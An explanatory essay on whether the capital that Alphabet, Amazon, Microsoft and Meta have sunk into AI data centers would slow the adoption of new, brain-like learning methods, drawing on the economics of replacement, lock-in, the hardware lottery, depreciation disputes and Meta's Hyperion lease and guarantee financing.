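# Sunk capital in AI data centers and the adoption of new learning methods

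## What sunk capital is and how it could slow a change of method

A sunk cost is money that a company has spent and cannot get back. Much of it begins as capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Not all capital expenditure is sunk. If a company can resell a used server for a third of its price, only the other two thirds is sunk. A power contract that the company cannot cancel works much like a sunk cost even before the first payment is due.

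Large technology companies are investing heavily in data centers, the buildings full of servers where they train and run AI models. Most of this equipment serves one way of building AI. If somebody finds a better way, that capital could matter a great deal or hardly at all.

On one view, sunk capital entrenches the scaling paradigm, which is improving AI mainly by training and running today's type of model with more compute and data. The owners' machines, contracts, staff and promises to investors are all tied to the present method, so they have reasons to keep funding it and to doubt its rivals. On the other view, the owners will adopt whatever works better, because past spending does not change what is cheapest in the future, they have the cash and engineers to move fast, and their competitors will switch if they do not. Either view could be right about some new methods and wrong about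 others, depending largely on whether the new method can use the machines that companies already own.

### Transformers, accelerators and brain-like methods

The present method uses the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer cuts text into short pieces called tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through many layers, each of which adjusts every token's numbers based on the surrounding tokens, and then predicts the next token. During training, an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and nudges billions of internal numbers, called weights, to make the next prediction slightly better. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices.

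An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks, which ordinary processors do slowly. Examples are Google's TPU and the GPU, a graphics processor originally designed for images and games. Dense training uses thousands of tightly linked accelerators that multiply large matrices in sync. Each chip does its share of a calculation, swaps results with the others and starts on the next round, so one slow chip or cable can hold up the rest. This is why companies pay for fast networks and a great deal of electric power in one place.

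A brain-like method would be a learning algorithm modelled on how the brain learns. Nobody has yet found one that rivals language models, so we can only guess what hardware it would need. *The Hardware Lottery*, a 2020 essay by Sara Hooker, lists several ways in which brains differ from deep neural networks. A network learns through global updates, in which an error at the output changes weights throughout the model, while brains seem to rely on local updates, in which connections change according to what happens near them. Brains also learn from far fewer labelled examples, keep old skills while they acquire new ones, and run on about as much power as an electric shaver. A method with these properties might gain little from thousands of chips working in step. But it might also run well on them, since an algorithm can use a principle from biology without copying the brain's hardware.

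### The replacement rule

Economists' standard rule is that an owner should replace a working machine only when the old machine's avoidable cost per unit of output exceeds the new machine's full cost per unit, including its purchase price. Avoidable costs are those that stop if the owner switches the machine off, such as electricity, staff and repairs. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis mention the rule in passing as a familiar reason why a firm may go on using inferior technology. The rule favors the existing machine because it counts the price of the new machine, which the owner has yet to pay, but not the price of the old one, which is gone whether or not the owner replaces it.

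When a company needs more capacity, however, it has to buy something either way, so neither option is sunk and it should take the one with the lower full cost. Tarr (1980), in *On the Explanation of the Efficient Diffusion of Technology Across Nations*, a working paper on the steel industry, relies heavily on this difference between replacement investment and expansion investment. An industry can have a small share of new equipment because its managers chose badly or because it grew slowly and seldom needed to buy anything, and the share alone is not enough to tell which.

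Suppose a data center's building and accelerators cost $6 for every unit of AI output they will produce over their lives, and electricity, staff and repairs add $4. The full cost is $10 a unit, of which $6 is sunk. Then a new kind of machine arrives that produces the same unit for $5, with $3 for equipment and $2 for running costs. The owner should still keep the old machines running, because switching them off saves $4 a unit and producing the same output on new machines costs $5. For extra capacity, the owner should buy only the new machines, because their full cost is $5 a unit instead of $10. Scrapping the old machines would make sense only if the full cost of the new ones fell below $4 a unit.

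Even so, the old technology's share of output can fall quickly when demand is growing. If demand grows by half every year, new machines meet all the growth, and no old machine wears out or is replaced, the old machines supply 67 percent of output after one year, 44 percent after two and 30 percent after three. Without growth in demand, they would still supply all of it.

An owner can lose most of the investment in the old machines and still keep them running. Competition among buyers of the new machine pushes the price of a unit toward $5. At that price, the old data center earns $1 a unit above its avoidable cost, while its owner had counted on earning $6 to recover the investment. A large write-off therefore doesn't mean that the old equipment is about to be shut down.

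Two assumptions in the example matter for AI. The first is that the old and new machines make the same product. If a brain-like method could do work that no transformer can do, the $4 figure would be irrelevant to that work, and owners would buy whatever the method needed as long as customers paid enough. The second is that the new method requires a new machine. If it were instead software that ran on the existing accelerators and doubled their output, the cost of a unit would drop from $4 to $2 with nothing to buy, and the owner should switch as soon as the software worked.

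Past spending most obviously slows a change of method when owners keep old machines because keeping them is cheaper. In *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on how past choices constrain present ones, Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence and points out that it lasts no longer than the service life of the obsolete equipment. Any longer delay in adopting a better method must have another cause.

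### The sunk cost fallacy

One way sunk capital could slow a change of method is through bad reasoning. People often continue with something because they have already paid for it, even when they would be better off stopping. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested this at a theater and found that customers who had paid more for their season tickets went to more plays over the following six months than those who had paid less, although both groups had already spent the money. They attributed this to a wish not to appear wasteful.

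*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) suggests that sunk costs sway many companies as well as theatergoers. The study looks at mergers in which the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares. After both sides sign, swings in the stock market change what the buyer ends up paying, for reasons that have little to do with the business it is buying, which makes the setting close to a natural experiment. When a swing raised the price by an amount equal to the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of such swings, buyers were later 8 to 9 percent less likely to sell the business. Guenzel finds the pattern consistent with individual people holding on to what they themselves paid for.

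The evidence is mixed. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, gave participants an initial investment and then asked whether they wanted to put in more money to continue the project. The study did not find the standard sunk cost bias. The merger result probably deserves more weight, because it concerns real companies and large sums. But an effect of 8 or 9 percent is modest, and selling a subsidiary is very different from changing a learning algorithm. An executive who has staked a career on a data center may well defend the method it serves for too long, but this alone is unlikely to hold back a whole industry if rivals are visibly gaining from the switch.

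### Profits that an innovation would replace

Even an owner who reasons perfectly may have less to gain from a new method than an outsider does. Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962, and Gilbert (2006) explains it and how later economists modified it in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*. For example, a monopolist might earn $100 million a year from its present technology and $130 million from a better one. Inventing the better one would be worth only $30 million a year to the monopolist, because the new profits would replace the old. The same invention would be worth $130 million a year to an entrant that earns nothing today and could take the whole market, so the entrant should be willing to spend more to find it. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect, a term from Jean Tirole.

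The profit that the old technology still earns weakens the incentive to change methods. A company with a huge data center but no profit has no profit to lose by changing, so strictly speaking the effect does not come from sunk costs, and it is not the sunk cost fallacy. Sunk capital matters because a data center that has already been paid for can bring in much more cash than its avoidable costs, and a new method might end that income.

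The argument reverses when the incumbent (a company that already owns large amounts of the established equipment) knows that an entrant will otherwise get the invention. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery examined this case in 1982. For example, the same monopolist might face a new technology that is better than the old one, but not by enough to drive it out of the market. If the entrant gets the invention, the two companies share the market, and the entrant earns $50 million a year while the incumbent earns $40 million. The entrant would pay up to $50 million a year for the invention. The incumbent would pay up to $90 million, the difference between what it would earn by keeping the market to itself and by sharing it.

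As Gilbert says, that result needs strong assumptions. The highest spender must be nearly certain to win the patent, and the patent must block every other way into the market. Jennifer Reinganum later modeled discovery as a matter of chance, where spending more only improves the odds. In her model, the incumbent again invests less than the challenger in inventions that would make the old technology worthless.

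A brain-like method good enough to make transformers obsolete looks most like the case that Reinganum studied, which would favor outsiders in the search for it. This effect is weaker in AI because several companies compete to sell language models, and Gilbert's survey finds that intense competition in the old product shrinks the profits a new one would replace. The effect also applies mainly to the search for the method. Once a rival is selling it, the incumbent will lose its old profits whether or not it adopts the method too.

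### Lock-in through complementary assets

Some technologies outlast the machines first built to use them. Puffert gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. George Stephenson took a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from horse-drawn coal tramways, and over half of the world's railway routes have it today, though none of the equipment that early nineteenth-century railways built to it is still in use. Track and wheels wear out at different times, so whichever is replaced first has to fit the other.

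Economists call it lock-in when past choices keep a technology in use although a better one exists. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) used the typewriter keyboard to identify three conditions that produce it. The parts of the system must depend on each other, as a keyboard is of little use to an office without typists who know its layout. Use must bring economies of scale, so that each new QWERTY machine gives typists more reason to learn QWERTY and each new typist gives offices more reason to buy it. And some of the investment must be hard to reverse, which in David's account was true of the typists' training. Typists could not easily change their habits, while manufacturers could by the 1890s change a keyboard cheaply, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew.

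The AI industry's investment in transformers extends beyond the data centers that get most of the attention. Engineers know how to train transformers, software libraries are tuned to them, and suppliers have planned products around them. A company could write off its accelerators in a single quarter and still have a staff that only knows how to work with transformers.

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) modeled the idea with technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In one version, the first adopter's payoff is 10 for technology A and 4 for technology B. Every ten adoptions raise A's payoff by 1 and B's by 3, so the two are equal after thirty adoptions each, and after ninety B's payoff is 31 and A's is 19. But adopters choose one at a time and consider only their immediate payoff. The first chooses A, which makes A slightly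 better for the next, and no one ever adopts B. In the paper's forerunner, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), adopters keep even obsolete equipment until it wears out, and only then choose a replacement. Lock-in still occurs in that model, even though no buyer has working old equipment when choosing.

Liebowitz and Margolis think that this proves much less than it seems to. They accept that history shapes what people use, and that people sometimes regret choices they made in ignorance. But they doubt that a mistake will persist once somebody knows about it and could fix it at a profit. If B is worth more in the long run, its owner can sell it below cost to the first thirty customers and make the money back from the rest. Arthur's model excludes this, because nobody in it owns or promotes either technology. Their earlier paper, *The Fable of the Keys* (1990),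 examined the most famous example and found virtually no evidence that the QWERTY keyboard is worse than the rival Dvorak layout. The ergonomic studies it cites give Dvorak an edge of 2 to 6 percent at most.

Puffert, on the other side, replies mainly that in the cases that interest economic historians, nobody knew early on which technology would turn out better, so nobody could have made the profitable bet. He also notes that the critics never addressed David's explanation that QWERTY won because typing schools taught touch-typing on it first.

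The critics' argument about coordination seems to hold for AI, but their argument about foresight seems weaker. A handful of companies own the data centers, employ the engineers and sell the models, so any one of them can bear early losses on a new method without first persuading thousands of people, as a new keyboard would require with offices and typists. But the company has to believe that the method will get better. Arthur's table gives B's later payoffs as well as its starting payoff of 4, while a company considering a brain-like method that does worse than this year's language model cannot look up what the ninetieth adoption would bring.

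### The hardware lottery

Hooker argues that hardware may make a good research idea look bad. An idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is deep learning. Most of the algorithmic parts were ready by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, which works out how each weight should change. But the processors of the day handled matrix multiplication badly, and researchers could not train networks with many layers. The field spent much of its effort on symbolic AI, which builds on explicit rules and suited the machines and programming languages available. In the 2000s, researchers began to train networks on GPUs. Deep learning had looked like a failure for decades mostly because it lacked suitable chips.

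Hooker thinks the same thing could be happening now to another method. Chips that do matrix multiplication very well do other operations comparatively badly. She points to capsule networks, an image-recognition design with some unusual operations, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs. Developing a new chip to suit them would have been a large gamble. She estimates that a next-generation chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and reports that hardware pays for itself only if its use lasts more than three years.

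The hardware lottery causes delay at an earlier stage than the replacement rule and the replacement effect. Those two concern a method that somebody already knows or suspects to be better, while in the hardware lottery nobody finds out that the method is better. This claim is very hard to test, as Hooker concedes, since nobody can rerun history with different chips. Capsule networks, for example, may have run badly on GPUs and also have been a mediocre idea. Her best case also gives some evidence against the delay. The chips that revived neural networks were designed for video games, so hardware built for one purpose can turn out to suit another that no one had in mind.

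### Four kinds of hardware need

How much this matters depends on what the new method runs on. The table gives invented costs for the four possibilities, assuming the owner's existing machines make a unit of output at an avoidable cost of $4.

| The new method | Cost of a unit with the new method | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Runs well on present accelerators | $2, on machines already in place | Switch at once |
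| Runs poorly on present accelerators | $8, on machines already in place | Stay with transformers unless better software brings the cost below $4 |
| Needs new chips | $5, including the chips | Keep the old machines running and expand with the new ones |
| Needs very little compute at all | $0.50, including equipment | Switch at once, and find other work for the old machines |

A better method could still have the $8 cost if it runs slowly on existing accelerators. Suppose it needs only a fifth of the arithmetic that a transformer needs, but accelerators do this arithmetic at a tenth of their usual speed. Each unit then takes twice as much machine time and costs twice as much. The hardware lottery matters most in cases like this, because a researcher who tries the method on the available machines sees only the doubled cost. A method that needs new chips has a similar problem, and somebody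 must also pay for the chips before anyone can be sure of the result.

Most of these obstacles would not apply to a method that needs very little compute. A small team could test it on a few machines, so existing hardware would do little to hide its merits, and under the replacement rule every owner should adopt it. Incumbents would also lose their main advantage, since a newcomer would not need a data center either.

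## What AI data center money buys and what a new algorithm could reuse

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $51.4 billion on capital equipment in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. It said the vast majority was technical infrastructure for AI. The term covers Alphabet's own TPUs, Nvidia GPUs, the data centers it builds or leases, and networking equipment. Alphabet told investors that about 65 percent of the quarter's technical infrastructure investment went to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, and 35 percent went to data centers, with useful lives of seven to 40 years (quoted in Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

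If all the quarter's spending had been split that way, about $33 billion would have gone to machines that Alphabet expects to retire around 2032, and the other $18 billion to structures, some of which should still be in use in the 2060s.

### How much the companies spend

Alphabet is one of four companies that dominate this spending. The figures below come from Fitzgerald, except Microsoft's figure for the quarter, which comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

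| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Expected for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $720–740 billion |

The quarterly total was 84 percent higher than a year earlier. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' capital expenditure over their histories at more than $2 trillion. They spent about a quarter of that, over $515 billion, in the first nine months of 2026.

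All these totals include spending that has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion, and the other $28 billion or so covered the rest of Amazon, including its warehouses. AWS also runs many ordinary websites and databases. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said two thirds of its latest quarter's spending went to short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs (the ordinary processors that run most software), because customers were building products that need both. Some of the money only maintains existing capacity. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that follows the company, reported that Microsoft's capital expenditure also covers replacements for servers and networking equipment at the end of their lives. The $2 trillion also includes equipment that the four companies bought before the transformer existed, much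 of which they must have scrapped by now.

Accounting rules can also change the totals. In July 2026, Microsoft adjusted its expected capital expenditure for the calendar year to about $175 billion without changing its investment plans. It had decided to spread the cost of its buildings over 25 years instead of 15. Under the accounting rules, this turned some of its future data center leases into a type that does not count as capital expenditure.

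Still, spending that nearly doubles in a year must be mostly expansion investment, and it continues to grow. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine large American and Chinese cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Under the replacement rule, this growth favors a new method, though the companies have already promised some of the money. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet alone has $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of leases that have not yet started.

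### The parts of a data center

The industry measures large data centers by the electric power they draw. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) cites an estimate of $25 billion to $30 billion in capital costs per gigawatt, enough to power about 750,000 American homes. At that price, Alphabet's third-quarter spending would pay for roughly two gigawatts. The estimate covers data centers that run finished models and excludes custom chips such as TPUs.

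Land, buildings and the grid connection depend least on the algorithm. A grid connection can power any equipment the owner installs, and S&P Global calls power the main constraint on new capacity. A site that already has a connection would therefore be valuable for almost any method that still needed many machines. Power equipment, such as switchgear, batteries and backup generators, is nearly as reusable.

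Cooling is more specific to the chips, because engineers design it for the heat they expect from each rack of servers. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warns that new chips are not drop-in replacements for old ones and may need new buildings, power and cooling. This limits reuse most when new chips run hotter than the old ones. A chip modelled on the brain might well run cooler, and the existing equipment would then be more than enough.

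Any method could use the network that connects the data center to the outside world. A second network links the accelerators so that they can work in step, and its value depends on how much data the chips need to exchange. The fastest memory sits in the same package as the accelerator, and an owner cannot move it to a different chip. A server's ordinary memory can keep serving its CPUs whatever happens to the accelerators.

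Low-level software consists of the compilers and small programs that turn a researcher's formulas into instructions for a particular chip. Writing it takes mainly engineers' time, so little of its cost appears in the companies' spending on data centers. It is also the part they would most often have to rewrite for a new algorithm.

The table compares these parts across the four kinds of hardware need. Alphabet splits its costs into only two groups, so the cost shares are for those groups rather than for each part. Placing land, power and cooling under "data centers" is an assumption. The last four columns are judgments about what would probably happen.

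| Component | Share of Alphabet's investment | Life in the accounts | Method runs well on present accelerators | Runs poorly on them | Needs new chips | Needs very little compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Part of the 35% | No depreciation | Kept | Kept | Kept | Surplus, easy to sell |
| Grid connection | Part of the 35% | 7–40 years | Kept | Kept | Kept | Surplus, useful to other industries |
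| Power equipment | Part of the 35% | 7–40 years | Kept | Kept | Mostly kept | Surplus |
| Cooling | Part of the 35% | 7–40 years | Kept | Kept | Kept or refitted | Surplus |
| Buildings | Part of the 35% | 7–40 years (25 at Microsoft) | Kept | Kept | Mostly kept | Surplus, hard to convert |
| Network | Part of the 65% | 6 years | Kept | Kept, perhaps underused | Outside links kept, links between chips doubtful | Mostly surplus |
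| Memory | Part of the 65% | 6 years | Kept | Kept | Server memory kept, accelerator memory not | Mostly surplus |
| Accelerators | Part of the 65% | 6 years | Kept | Usable but slow | Left to run transformers | Mostly surplus |
| Low-level software | Little or none | 3 years at Microsoft | Mostly kept | Partly rewritten | Rewritten | Partly rewritten |

If the new method needs new chips, an owner in Alphabet's position could reuse at least the 35 percent, with some refitting. It would also keep part of the 65 percent, because that share includes CPUs, server memory and outside links. Most of what it could not reuse would have needed replacing within about six years anyway.

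Owners can also stop buying this equipment fairly quickly. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts in July that if demand changed, the company would slow its purchases of CPUs and GPUs, which have relatively short lead times, and could change the timing of much of its construction. CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* reported in 2025 that Microsoft tries to match the lives of its short-lived assets to the length of its customers' contracts. Hood was talking about a glut of data centers, but the same flexibility would help a company that wanted to change chips.

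A method that needs very little compute would do the most lasting damage to the long-lived assets, because an unwanted building can be a burden for decades, compared with six years at most for a server. Microsoft's 25-year estimate is reasonable if each building will house about four generations of servers, but very optimistic if the second generation needs only one room.

### What accelerators are built to do

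Whether a method can use the existing machines depends mostly on the accelerators. These chips are fast at multiplying large matrices because the work involves unusually many calculations for each number read from memory. Multiplying two matrices with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns each takes about a trillion additions and multiplications, but they contain only 128 million numbers in total. The chip can use each number thousands of times, so it spends little time waiting for memory. Designers therefore fill much of the chip with units that only multiply and add.

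These units handle low-precision numbers. Scientific software often stores a number in 64 bits, while accelerators commonly use 16 or 8 and sometimes 4. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need smaller circuits, so the chip can do more arithmetic per second. Transformers tolerate this rounding. A method that learns through many tiny changes might not, because rounding could erase each change before the next is added.

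The third specialty is communication, through the fast links between chips that dense training requires.

The large companies mostly own chips that their engineers can program for other work. A GPU can run almost any calculation that splits into many similar pieces, including weather models and simulations of molecules. A TPU is more specialized, but it also has units for operations other than matrix multiplication. At least one start-up, by contrast, has designed a chip that runs only transformers. Reprogramming cannot change the fact that the hardware has a huge capacity for arithmetic and a much smaller capacity for fetching numbers.

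That balance would be a serious problem for some brain-like methods, which would learn from one experience at a time, as an animal does. A transformer in training processes thousands of tokens together, so the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for all of them. If the weights changed after every token, the chip would have to fetch each weight to do just one multiplication and one addition. If it could do 500 operations in the time it takes to fetch one number, it would be using only 0.4 percent of its capacity for arithmetic. Running many copies of the model at once would not help if each copy had learned something different, because the chip would have to fetch each copy's weights separately.

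Local updates, the other difference between the brain and current neural networks that Hooker stressed, would suit existing hardware much better. If each connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, the changes for a whole layer form a matrix, which an accelerator can calculate for many examples at once by multiplying two other matrices. The chips would also exchange less data, since no error signal would have to travel back through the entire model. Such a method could run very well on today's accelerators and waste only part of the money their owners spent on fast links. How well a brain-like method runs on existing machines therefore depends on which features of the brain it copies.

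The companies are also fitting chips and models more closely to each other. S&P Global describes Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft as shifting more work to their own accelerators and models. Microsoft designs its models together with its Maia 200 chip and gets 40 percent better performance per watt when it runs them on that chip. Gains like this make the present method harder to beat on existing machines, and chips designed around one family of models may be less suited to a very different algorithm.

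Better software, however, can make a poor match tolerable. Microsoft said it had increased the throughput of its Copilot assistants fourfold since the start of 2026 by optimizing chips, systems and software. If engineers achieved a fourfold gain for the method that costs $8 a unit in the earlier example, the cost would fall to $2, well under the $4 at which the owner should switch. The comparison is rough because some of Microsoft's gain came from hardware. But engineers have spent years tuning transformer software, and a new method would start with almost none of that work done.

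Hood called Microsoft's infrastructure "pretty fungible", meaning that it can serve customers whichever model they choose. This shows that owners can switch easily between transformers, but it is weak evidence that they could switch as easily to a model that isn't a transformer.

### The dispute over useful lives

There is disagreement about how soon the accelerators will need replacing anyway. Each company estimates how long it will use an asset, known as the asset's useful life, and spreads the cost over those years as an expense called depreciation. In Rajgopal's example, a $40,000 chip with a useful life of four years adds $10,000 a year to expenses. If the company assumes eight years instead, the chip adds $5,000 a year, and reported profit rises although nothing real has changed.

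The large companies have mostly lengthened the useful lives they assign to their equipment. For servers, three or four years used to be common, and five or six is common now (Cooper, 2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*). Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022, citing more efficient software and advances in technology in its filings, as quoted in Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*. In early 2025, Amazon cut the life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing faster technological development, particularly in AI. In the same reporting season, Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers and network equipment to five and a half years.

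Michael Burry, the investor whose bet against American mortgages featured in *The Big Short*, attacked these estimates in late 2025. He called understating depreciation "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the industry would do so by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. If he is right, the chips will stop being useful well before the companies assume in their accounts, and some of the profits they now report will turn into losses later.

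Cooper is not persuaded, because two companies can use the same server for different lengths of time and both be right about its useful life. Their annual expenses may also differ less than the gap in years suggests. For example, a company that buys a server for $100 and expects to sell it for $40 after three years should record $20 a year in depreciation. A company that keeps the same server for six years, until it is worth nothing, should record $16.67. Executives also have a reason to be realistic, because if they overestimate how long equipment will last, they have to record the remaining expense later. When Amazon shortened its servers' estimated lives, it also recorded about $920 million in charges on equipment it had decided to retire early.

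Cooper accepts that depreciation may be too low in the early years of an AI data center. He attributes this to American accounting rules, which do not require a company to depreciate each major part of an asset over its own life.

The argument continued in November 2026, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at a conference that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal replies that the fact that an old chip still works doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough. A working chip can be worth little because a rival with newer chips can do the same work for less.

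Rental prices can show whether old chips are still useful without relying on the owners' word, because customers would not pay well to rent useless chips. In July 2026, Hood said that demand still exceeded supply and that some spot-market prices, which customers pay for capacity without a long contract, reflected this. That counts against the claim that older chips were already becoming worthless. But Rajgopal points out that the market for used AI chips is thin and that its prices swing with shortages and gluts, so one season's prices cannot establish how long a chip will stay useful.

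Burry's charge of fraud seems too strong, because the companies disclose their estimates of how long their chips will last, and one of them has shortened its estimate. His doubt about those estimates is harder to dismiss, because the accelerators bought in 2025 and 2026 have not yet reached the ages in dispute. If he is right, shorter chip lives would help a new algorithm gain adoption, because owners who have to replace their chips every three years have twice as many chances to change methods as owners who replace them every six.

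High rents also depend on the present method, because they reflect customers' demand for more capacity to run today's models. If a better method needed different chips, customers could leave quickly, and rents could fall to little more than the cost of electricity and repairs long before the existing chips wore out.

### What is still on the books after three years

The quarterly figures for Alphabet's capital expenditure in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) add up to about $160 billion for the year to September 2026. If 65 percent of that went to servers and networking, as in the latest quarter, the year's equipment cost about $104 billion. Under straight-line depreciation, a company records an equal share of the cost each year until the full cost has been recorded. The table assumes that the equipment has no resale value at the end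 of that period.

| Useful life | Expense each year | Still on the books after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years (Alphabet) | $17.3 billion | $52 billion |
| 5.5 years (Meta) | $18.9 billion | $47 billion |
| 5 years (Amazon, for some equipment) | $20.8 billion | $42 billion |
| 4 years (Microsoft until 2022) | $26 billion | $26 billion |
| 3 years | $34.7 billion | Nothing |

Alphabet depreciates its equipment over six years, so half the cost is still on its books after three. If a new method made the equipment worthless at that point, the company would have to report a $52 billion loss, about twice its profit for the third quarter of 2026.

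A company's whole stock of servers is newer than this example suggests, because spending has grown so fast. Suppose a company doubles its purchases every year, as Alphabet has nearly been doing, and depreciates them over six years. Just after each year's purchase, 85 percent of what it paid for the servers it still owns has yet to be depreciated, and the newest servers account for 60 percent of that remaining value. Rijo reports that depreciation also lags spending in Alphabet's accounts, where it was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, less than a sixth of what the company spent on new equipment.

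These book values affect when the owner has to report a loss, but they should not affect whether it keeps a machine running. Rajgopal explains that American rules require a company to write equipment down when the cash expected from using and eventually selling the equipment falls below its book value. The owner of the old data center in the earlier example would have to write its machines down while they were still worth running.

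## Meta's Hyperion campus: leases, guarantees and power contracts

Technology companies also depend on data centers that others own. Meta's largest project, Hyperion, is a campus under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Bond investors are supplying most of the money, and Meta will be the tenant. Meta's contracts determine how easily it could leave if learning methods changed.

### How the financing works

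In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture to build and own the campus. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital hold 80 percent of the venture and Meta holds 20 percent. The expected cost of about $27 billion covers the buildings and the long-lived equipment for power, cooling and connections, but not servers.

Meta gave the venture land and unfinished construction work. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion.

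Most of the rest is borrowed. Beignet Investor, a company created for the deal, sold $27.3 billion of bonds that pay 6.58 percent interest and mature in May 2049, according to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an unsigned compilation of documents and press reports. The bond manager PIMCO bought about $18 billion of them, and Fortune (2025) reported that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion. Blue Owl's 80 percent share of the building costs is about $21.6 billion, less than the bonds raised. Part of the difference probably pays the interest, about $1.8 billion a year, until Meta starts paying rent.

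That happens in 2029. In its first-quarter filing, Meta (2026) put its initial four-year leases at $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. The investment blogger findvalue23 writes in *Study* that Meta owes the rent even if construction runs late, though it gets credits later, and that Meta covers any costs above 105 percent of the budget.

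The venture's debt runs until 2049, but Meta, its only tenant, could leave in 2033. Few investors would lend on those terms alone, so Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends or does not renew a lease, and certain other conditions are met, it must pay the difference between a guaranteed amount and what the property is then worth. The guaranteed amounts total about $28 billion at first and fall over time. MTS cites an analysis by Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan, who found that they always exceed the outstanding debt. Meta can decline to renew after four, eight, 12 or 16 years, so the guarantee seems to cover every exit.

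Meta pays extra for this arrangement. findvalue23 compares the 6.58 percent rate with 5.44 percent on Meta's own bonds due in 2053. On $27.3 billion, the gap is about $310 million in the first year. In return, Meta gets a right to leave and keeps the bonds off its balance sheet. Meta says it leaves them off because it does not control the decisions that matter most to the venture, such as finding new tenants or selling buildings. It also records nothing for the guarantee because it considers a payment unlikely.

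### Who loses if the campus falls in value

Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, when the guaranteed amount has fallen to $25 billion and the venture still owes bondholders $24 billion. Both figures are invented, and the table assumes the venture sells the campus at its market value.

| Value of the campus | Meta pays under the guarantee | Bondholders get back | Left for the venture's owners |
|---|---|---|---|
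| $30 billion | Nothing | $24 billion | $6 billion |
| $20 billion | $5 billion | $24 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 billion | $15 billion | $24 billion | $1 billion |

Bondholders lose nothing in any of these cases, as long as Meta can pay. Blue Owl's funds could lose most of what they invested, though they would keep any income already received, and Meta would lose money on both its 20 percent share and the guarantee. MTS also cites Cembalest's claim that Meta promised Blue Owl a minimum return, which Meta's announcement does not mention. If he is right, Meta would bear even more of the loss.

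The guarantee makes leaving most expensive when a change of method has most reduced the campus's value. If the campus is worth $20 billion, Meta pays $5 billion to leave and avoids about $12.3 billion of rent over the next four years, assuming the rent stays the same. If it is worth $10 billion, leaving costs $15 billion, which is more than the rent. Meta might then renew the leases on buildings it hardly needs, because the guaranteed amount will be lower at the next exit. It could still fill them with any machines it chose.

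The ratings agencies disagree about how much Meta's guarantee matters. IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) reports that S&P, which Beignet hired to analyze the deal, does not count the guarantee toward Meta's debt because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above the guaranteed amount. Moody's thinks the accounting does not match the deal's expected economics. Meta's auditor, EY, approved the accounting but found it "especially challenging" to judge whether the venture belonged on Meta's balance sheet.

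S&P's reasoning is sensible if Meta leaves for reasons of its own and another company wants the space. But a method that needed very little compute would reduce demand for every large data center, and an appraisal made during a shortage of capacity is a poor guide to prices after such a change. The Information reports that S&P's analysts considered the deal fairly risky by itself and that Meta's backing lowered the risk. S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta's own rating.

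IFR also reports that initial leases on data centers used to run for 10 to 15 years, but some now run for only four because companies fear that chips will quickly become obsolete and doubt that AI will be profitable. So companies are already paying for some freedom to change their plans. Fitzgerald notes that Meta also has a 20 percent share of a similar project in Texas, where its lease starts in 2028.

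### The gas plants

The campus also needs new power plants, which the utility Entergy Louisiana is building. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* lists the campus at 2.064 gigawatts. In 2025, regulators approved three gas turbines with a combined capacity of about 2.26 gigawatts, according to MTS.

Entergy now wants to build seven more plants for an expansion. One of the earlier plants is already over its original budget (Hawkins, 2026, *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval*, November). The Louisiana Public Service Commission plans to vote on the seven new plants on December 16. Local groups have asked a court to stop the vote, arguing that the commission adopted its fast-track procedure without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

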